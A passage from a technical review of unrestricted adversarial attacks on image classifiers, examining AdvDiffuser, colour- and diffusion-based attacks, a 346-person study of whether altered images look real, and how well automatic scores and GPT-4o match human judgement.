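That conflict also shapes more recent work. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats visual similarity and attack strength as competing preferences of the attacker and tries to align the diffusion model with both. *NatADiff* (2025) steers the diffusion process with what it calls adversarial boundary guidance. FogFool, another new attack, needs no generator and optimises a fog formula instead.

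AdvPP, by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2024), is another diffusion-based attack and one of the few whose original evaluation used human raters. Fazlija and colleagues found that the evaluations of ACA, DiffAttack and AdvDiffuser instead used automatic measures, which predict human perception poorly. They also consider the existing rating studies inadequate because they typically lack safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants are needed. Their own test asked people about both colour-based and diffusion-based attacks.

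### AdvDiffuser

Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, put a small norm-bounded attack inside every denoising step. The method first asks which parts of the photograph matter most to the classifier's score for the correct class, using a technique called Grad-CAM, and turns the answer into a mask m with values between 0 and 1. Each step then does three things:

1. The diffusion model removes some noise.
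2. PGD changes the result to mislead the classifier, within an L2 limit that shrinks as the noise does.
3. The method blends the attacked picture with a copy of the original that has the same amount of noise:

new picture = m × noisy original + (1 − m) × attacked picture

Where m is 0.9, nine-tenths of the new value comes from the original and one-tenth from the attack; where m is 0.1, these shares are reversed. The important object should therefore stay nearly the same while the background changes. The L2 limit applies to each step separately, so it doesn't cap the finished picture's distance from the original, but later denoising should remove changes that look like noise.

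One weakness of the mask is that it comes from the attacked classifier, so it shows what that classifier relies on rather than what people look at. If a classifier recognises boats mostly by the water, the mask protects the water but not the boat.

With access to the weights, AdvDiffuser reduced the accuracy of three adversarially trained ImageNet networks to between 0.2% and 0.6%. Norm-bounded attacks at 4/255 leave the same networks at 29% to 38%. AdvDiffuser's images had a structural similarity of at least 0.97 to the originals, so it changes far less of the picture than ACA does.

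The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. The paper claims success rates near 100% against the strongest models, but its table of "success rates" lists 0.27% for an ordinary network and about 10 to 12% for three robust ones. These figures only make sense as the accuracy remaining after the attack, which would put success against the robust networks at about 88 to 90%. The evidence for realism is again distance scores and sample pictures, and no human raters checked whether the images still matched their labels.

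### Training on the altered images

An obvious defence against recoloured or regenerated pictures is to train the classifier on them, and this worked well for the hue and saturation shift. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 on original and randomly colour-shifted images, which raised its accuracy under their attack from 5.7% to 69.1% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 93.6% to 89.9%. Random shifts were enough because the attack varies only two numbers, so training can cover most of the possible shifts. Hosseini and Poovendran expected the network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change.

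Chen and colleagues tried the harder version with AdvDiffuser. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on its images and tested them against attacks the networks hadn't seen. One network was trained on altered photographs, and another on adversarial images the diffusion model made from scratch. The last column shows a network trained in the usual way against L2 pixel changes. An ordinary network of the baseline design has a clean accuracy of 94.7%.

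| Test | Trained on altered photographs | Trained on images made from scratch | Trained against L2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.8% | 61.2% | 90.2% |
| L∞ attack at 8/255 | 8.0% | 22.8% | 33.4% |
| L2 attack at 1 | 7.8% | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| JPEG attack | 3.0% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 39.0% | 34.4% | 38.0% |
| Perceptual attack (LPA) | 35.6% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| Bending (StAdv) | 1.5% | 6.8% | 0.4% |

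The paper presents this as better robustness to unseen attacks, but most of the improvement comes from one attack, LPA. Averaged over the six attacks, the networks score 15.8%, 22.9% and 19.5%, so the network trained on altered photographs is worse overall than the L2-trained one. It is barely better even against recolouring. Training on images made from scratch gives a small gain on average but lowers clean accuracy by 33.5 points compared with ordinary training.

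Clean accuracy fell in both of these experiments. The DiffAttack paper had suggested that images like these might raise it, because their changes are more meaningful than pixel noise. Wrong labels could be part of the reason for the drop. If some of the images made from scratch don't show the intended class, the network learns the wrong answer from them.

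## A human test of whether unrestricted attacks look unmodified

Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate how real images altered by six unrestricted attacks look. SemAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA rebuild the photograph with a diffusion model. For every attack, people rated the altered images as much less real, on average, than ordinary photographs.

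### Screening and rating

All six attacks targeted the same model, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, which was the most robust ResNet-50 that RobustBench listed for that limit. Pixel changes too small to see would have fooled an ordinary network, so fooling one would have shown little about attacks that go beyond such changes.

The photographs came from the ImageNet validation set. The team kept those that show exactly one ImageNet object, picked about five per class that the target model classified correctly with the most confidence, and removed any with watermarks, filters or other signs of editing. That left 2,966 photographs. The team ran each attack on all of them, and people rated only the altered versions that fooled the target model.

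A separate group of 50 to 74 people judged each attack. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and earned about £2.70 for some 18 minutes. They first had to pass two checks:

- **Colour vision.** They looked at five dotted pictures and named the hidden digit, or said that there was none. One mistake disqualified them.
- **Comprehension.** They read examples of edits, such as filters, recolouring and noise, and then had to find the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The team had made these edits with an ordinary photo editor, so the pairs didn't teach anyone the look of a particular attack.

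Each participant then rated 106 pictures, one at a time, on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were real photographs, 50 were altered, and six were attention checks. The program drew the pictures at random, so most appeared without their counterpart. The team excluded anyone who failed two or more attention checks. They invited 599 people and got 346 usable sets of ratings.

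### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test produces a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed difference between two groups would be if their averages were the same. If the p-value is below 0.05, researchers usually conclude that the groups differ. A larger p-value doesn't show that they are the same, because a small or noisy study often misses a real difference. If it did count as proof that nobody notices an attack, the attack's developers could get that result just by asking too few people.

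An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the averages differ by more than a set tolerance unless the data refute this. Fazlija and colleagues used two one-sided tests. Let Δ be the average rating of real photographs minus that of altered ones. With a tolerance of 0.2, one test has to reject Δ < −0.2 and the other Δ > 0.2. The altered images count as equivalent to real ones only if both tests succeed.

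The two invented studies below show how the verdicts can differ. The standard error is the typical error in the estimated gap.

| Invented study | Gap | Standard error | Ordinary test | Test of Δ < −0.2 | Test of Δ > 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few raters | 0.5 | 0.4 | p = 0.21 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.77 |
| Many raters | 0.1 | 0.05 | p = 0.046 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |

The first study finds no statistically significant difference, but it fails the equivalence test because the true gap could easily be 1. The second study passes because its difference, though statistically significant, is too small to matter.

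The team based the tolerance of 0.2 on the first three experiments. For each of the three attacks, they drew 50 million random subsets of 50 raters and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied. In the SemAdv group, where the overall average was 0.92, subset averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. The tolerance therefore reflects how much ratings vary with the choice of raters, not how suspicious a picture must look before someone acts on it. A different tolerance would be defensible, but a modest change would not affect the results because they are far from 0.2.

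### Ratings and success rates

The success rate is the share of the 2,966 photographs on which the attack fooled the target. The gap is the difference between the two unrounded ratings.

| Attack | Success rate | Rating of real photographs | Rating of altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
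| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

The largest possible gap is 4. AdvPP's gap is more than five times the tolerance, and NCF's is more than thirteen times. Fazlija and colleagues include this tolerance in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, so by their standard none of the six attacks typically produces one. The altered images may still qualify under the broader definition of Song, Kushman and colleagues.

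AdvPP is the hardest of the six attacks to notice but fooled the target on only 8% of the photographs, while NCF fooled it on 92% and is the easiest to notice. Fazlija and colleagues write that success against the classifier doesn't correlate with imperceptibility, but there appears to be a trade-off in their figures. The rank correlation between success rate and gap across the six attacks is 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

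A seventh experiment, in the paper's appendix, fits this pattern. It tested GA-DMI-FSA, which looks for the smallest change that will fool a network the attacker can't inspect. The attack's gap was 1.01, slightly below AdvPP's, but it fooled the target on only 3.6% of the photographs. Including it raises the rank correlation to 0.82, though seven attacks are still too few to be conclusive.

The comparison is also uneven because people saw only images that fooled the target. AdvPP's 241 successes presumably came from the photographs on which the target was easiest to fool, where a slight edit may have been enough. NCF's roughly 2,700 successes include nearly every photograph. Comparing the attacks only on photographs where all of them succeeded would be fairer.

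The team expected the diffusion-based attacks to look more convincing than the colour-based ones. AdvPP and ACA did, but DiffAttack had a larger gap than SemAdv, the oldest and simplest of the six. NCF often put strong colours over the whole picture, and cAdv left distinct patches of colour. DiffAttack garbled text and made some surfaces unnaturally smooth. AdvPP mostly sharpened edges and bent parts of the background.

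AdvPP and ACA also seem to have made people less sure of the real photographs, which got lower ratings in those two groups. Participants in these groups spent about eight seconds on each image, compared with about six in the others. We would expect this if the altered images were harder to pick out, though different people took part in each experiment. The average rating of real photographs varied by 0.44 between groups, more than twice the tolerance, so it is hard to compare ratings of altered images across attacks without also looking at how each group rated the real ones.

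### What a p-value of 1.000 establishes

The test of Δ > 0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000 for all six attacks. Taken alone, this means the study failed to show equivalence. Fazlija and colleagues present the six failures as significant evidence that people notice the changes. But failing an equivalence test doesn't prove a difference, just as failing an ordinary test doesn't prove sameness. A study with only three raters would probably fail too, because it would have so little data.

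A p-value this close to 1 is more informative than 0.3 would be. Reversing the one-sided test, so that the null hypothesis is a gap of 0.2 or less, gives a p-value of 1 minus the original. If the original rounds to 1.000, the reversed p-value is at most 0.0005. For GA-DMI-FSA, the reported 0.99985 becomes 0.00015. The data therefore reject the claim that the gap is within the tolerance, and the team's conclusion is right even though the reported test doesn't establish it directly.

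The p-values don't measure how visible an attack is. AdvPP and NCF both have a p-value of 1.000, although one gap is more than twice the other. The p-values from the other half of the procedure were all below 10⁻²², but they only reject the hypothesis, which no one had proposed, that people find altered images *more* real than photographs by over 0.2.

### ImageNet-C pictures as obvious fakes

Three of the six attention checks were ImageNet-C images at severity 5, the highest level. Raters passed these checks only by rating the images "probably" or "definitely" modified. The other three were photographs with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Only 25 people across the six experiments failed two or more checks.

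ImageNet-C's corruptions have plausible origins, but the study used them as the clearest available examples of images that look modified. People flagged these images partly because the instructions listed noise and unusual colours as modifications. A photograph of real fog might also pass as unmodified, even though ImageNet-C's simulated fog does not. The checks used only the highest severity, so they don't show how mild a corruption must be before people take it for part of the photograph.

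### Automatic scores

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also tested cheaper substitutes. The table lists the attacks from least to most noticeable to people. Lower distances and higher TOPIQ scores are better. The last column gives the share of altered images that the language model GPT-4o rated as modified.

| Attack | Human gap | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | TOPIQ | GPT-4o |
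|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 | 29% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 61% |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 | 89% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 | 90% |
| NCF | 2.72 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 | 95% |

#### Distances between collections

NCF, the most visible attack, scored by far the best on the Fréchet distance between the altered and real collections, computed here from DINOv2 features, and AdvPP scored the worst. This ranking is almost the exact reverse of the human one, with a rank correlation of −0.94. NCF also ranked first on a combined score from eight automatic measures.

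The number of images probably explains much of this. The Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small collections, and NCF had more than eleven times as many images as AdvPP. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) warns that a popular version of this distance is sensitive to sample size on small adversarial sets. The kernel distance, whose usual formula corrects for sample size, put SemAdv and AdvPP in the top two places. But it still ranked NCF third and ACA fifth, so correcting for sample size doesn't bring the ranking close to human judgement.

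#### Comparing each image with its original

TOPIQ scores each altered image against its original, giving more weight to the regions most important to the image's meaning. Among 15 measures of this kind, including SSIM and LPIPS, its scores matched human ratings most consistently. But its rank correlation with the ratings of individual images was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. It also ranked the attacks against each other little better than chance, placing ACA last and NCF above cAdv.

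Noise in the ratings accounts for some of this. The NCF group gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered images, fewer than two per image, and no score can closely match one or two people's opinions. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and TOPIQ's correlation with those ratings was only 0.10.

TOPIQ also differs from the human ratings because it measures how much a picture has changed from its original, while the raters saw each picture without its original.

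*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* recommends reporting several measures, because individual measures give conflicting results and an optimiser can attack them. The paper reports nine. Using several makes it harder to pick one flattering score, but their errors don't necessarily cancel out, as the combined score in Fazlija and colleagues' study shows. Beyond photographs, *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) makes the same criticism of the usual measures for adversarial recordings of human movement, and proposes one based on muscle activity.

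#### Image generators as judges

An image generator learns what pictures usually look like, so its errors might show which pictures look wrong to people. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested this with 25 image and video generators. The method adds noise to a picture, measures the generator's error in predicting the noise or a related quantity, and averages that error over many noise levels. It then subtracts the original picture's error from the edited version's. A positive result means that the edit made the picture less typical of what the generator learned.

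The edits rearranged what was already in the picture. In 140 faces, Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth vertically, then showed the faces upright and upside down. In 288 computer-rendered scenes, Fukiage mirrored shadows, reflections or the lighting on an object. People rated every picture for naturalness on a five-point scale.

For the best generators, the difference in error correlated with the drop in human ratings at 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. For the median generator, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.33. Standard quality measures that compare an image with its original had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.25, and those that use a single image were close to zero.

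The subtraction was essential, so the method needs the original photograph. A generator's error on a single picture hardly correlated with the picture's rating, because the error depends mostly on what the scene contains and how complex it is. This agrees with Theis's argument that a probable image is not the same as a realistic one.

Nobody appears to have tried this score on adversarial images, and it may work poorly on them for two reasons. People strongly disliked reflections of the wrong colour, but these hardly changed the generators' scores, and SemAdv, cAdv and NCF all change colour. AdvPP, ACA and DiffAttack build their images with a diffusion model, so another diffusion model might score those images as unsurprising even where people see a flaw.

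### Language models as judges

Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o a version of the instructions that people had received and asked it to rate each image separately. It gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs and negative ratings to 89 to 95% of the images from four of the attacks. It recognised only 29% of the AdvPP images as modified. Its average rating for all the AdvPP images was +0.50, while people's average was −0.52.

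GPT-4o is therefore useful mainly for ruling attacks out. If it flags most of an attack's images, people probably will too, and the check costs about $5 instead of $293. People may still flag images that GPT-4o doesn't. Its ranking of the six attacks was close to people's (a rank correlation of 0.83), much closer than the rankings from TOPIQ or either distance.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with a model from 2026. The closest studies test whether newer models can spot images made entirely by AI. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), which used AI-generated faces, GPT-4o was right on 28 of 48 images, GPT-5 on 31, and Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 on 37 each. With so few images, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

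*TextFake* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on text-heavy pictures. Their accuracy on Turkish text was 67%, 77% and 92%, respectively. It prompted the models to inspect letter shapes and other fine details rather than judge whether a picture "looks real", because a fake can be plausible as a whole and still have badly drawn letters. GPT-4o had to answer with a single number, without reasoning, so a better prompt might help on AdvPP as much as a newer model would. Neither study used images found by searching for classification errors, so both are indirect evidence.

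*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer, because it used an optimiser to design clouds in a satellite image that would mislead a system that searches for and describes such images. Of 30 people, 21 called the clouds artificial. Of 37 votes from vision-language models, 19 were for artificial and 18 for natural. The models were again less likely than people to call the clouds artificial, but this was one image, and a difference of that size could be chance. We also can't tell from the 21 votes how many people would have called a real cloud artificial.

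Some attacks now use a language model to judge how natural their images look. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes an attack in which a small multimodal model, Gemma 4 E4B, writes instructions for changing a photograph's background, weather or materials, and an image editor carries them out. The attack keeps the instructions that bring the classifier closest to an error and combines them.

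When an edited picture fools the classifier, Gemma compares it with the original to check whether the edit is plausible and the main subject is still the same. If Gemma rejects the picture, the reason is added to the next round of instructions. This check should remove obvious failures, but the search now adapts to Gemma as well as to the classifier, so it will tend to find pictures whose flaws Gemma doesn't detect. GPT-4o's result on AdvPP suggests there could be many of these, so Gemma's approval is weak evidence of how people would judge a picture.

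### Human studies with more favourable results

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) reports nearly the opposite result for a different kind of attack, which adds the damage traffic signs pick up with age. Thirty-two people rated ten groups of pictures from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Each group contained a real sign, a worn one from this attack, and others altered with laser light or shadows. Real signs averaged 4.17, and the paper reports the worn signs scored close to that.

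The two results can both be right. Scratched signs are common, so people may call one realistic even when they notice the damage. Fazlija and colleagues asked whether a picture looked modified, which is a harder test for a visible change to pass. The worn signs may also have looked better because they were shown beside laser marks. The paper's statistical analysis tests for differences between the methods, so finding none between worn and real signs would not show that they are equivalent.

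The results for cAdv conflict more directly. Bhattad and colleagues' workers chose its images as the realistic ones almost half the time, but Fazlija and colleagues' raters gave them an average of −1.67. The earlier workers had three seconds and chose between two pictures, and the attack had to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. The later raters had as long as they wanted, had just studied examples of unnatural colour, and saw images that had to fool a robust network. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

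### What the ratings leave open

The robust target may have forced the attacks to make cruder edits. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the colour changes look stronger than in the original papers. The chosen photographs were also harder to attack, because the target was unusually confident about all of them.

To test whether the results depend on the target network, the team ran the altered images through four ordinary classifiers. The number of classifiers an image fooled was not clearly related to how modified it looked (rank correlations were between −0.16 and 0.08). But the attacks had made all of these images to fool the robust network, so this check can't show how subtle an attack on an ordinary network would look. Testing that would require new images and new ratings.

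ImageNet photographs are old and often of poor quality. The instructions warned people about this, but real photographs still averaged only 0.87 on a scale that goes up to 2. With sharper modern photographs, people would probably trust the real ones more, and the gaps might well grow. This limitation is therefore a weak defense of the attacks.

The raters also knew that some pictures were modified, and a leaderboard rewarded them for finding the right ones. Someone scrolling past a picture online would presumably notice less. The raters were mostly young (median age 29) and many were South African, but the gap stayed well above the tolerance in every age group. The raters used their own screens, which may have hidden some faint edits. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) avoided this by having everyone judge its images in one room on the same monitor.

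The averages don't show how individual images were rated. If half of AdvPP's images looked exactly as real as the photographs, with a rating of 0.59, and the other half averaged −1.63, the overall average would still be the −0.52 that the study found. An attacker who needs only one convincing picture could make many and submit the best. The study shows that none of these attacks reliably produces unnoticed edits, but it doesn't rule out that some occasionally do. The ratings of individual images are public, and AdvPP has about ten per image, so anyone could check whether some of its images looked as real as the photographs.

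The participants did not say what the pictures showed, so the success rates assume that the modified images still show the objects named in their original labels. This is doubtful for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract way. The four ordinary classifiers labelled 27 to 36% of ACA's images correctly, compared with 85 to 91% of AdvPP's. ACA's lower figures may mean that the attack transfers well between networks, or that some of its pictures no longer show the object, and only labels from people could show which explanation is right.

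The ImageNet-UA study had collected such labels for its visible distortions, and *NatADiff* collected them for a diffusion-based attack. Its 22 participants looked at 60 altered images and said whether each showed the true class, the attack's target class, or neither. They saw the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%, so roughly one in eleven apparent successes may not have been a classifier error. *NatADiff* notes that an attacker could inspect the images and discard those that no longer show the true class, but published success rates normally include them.
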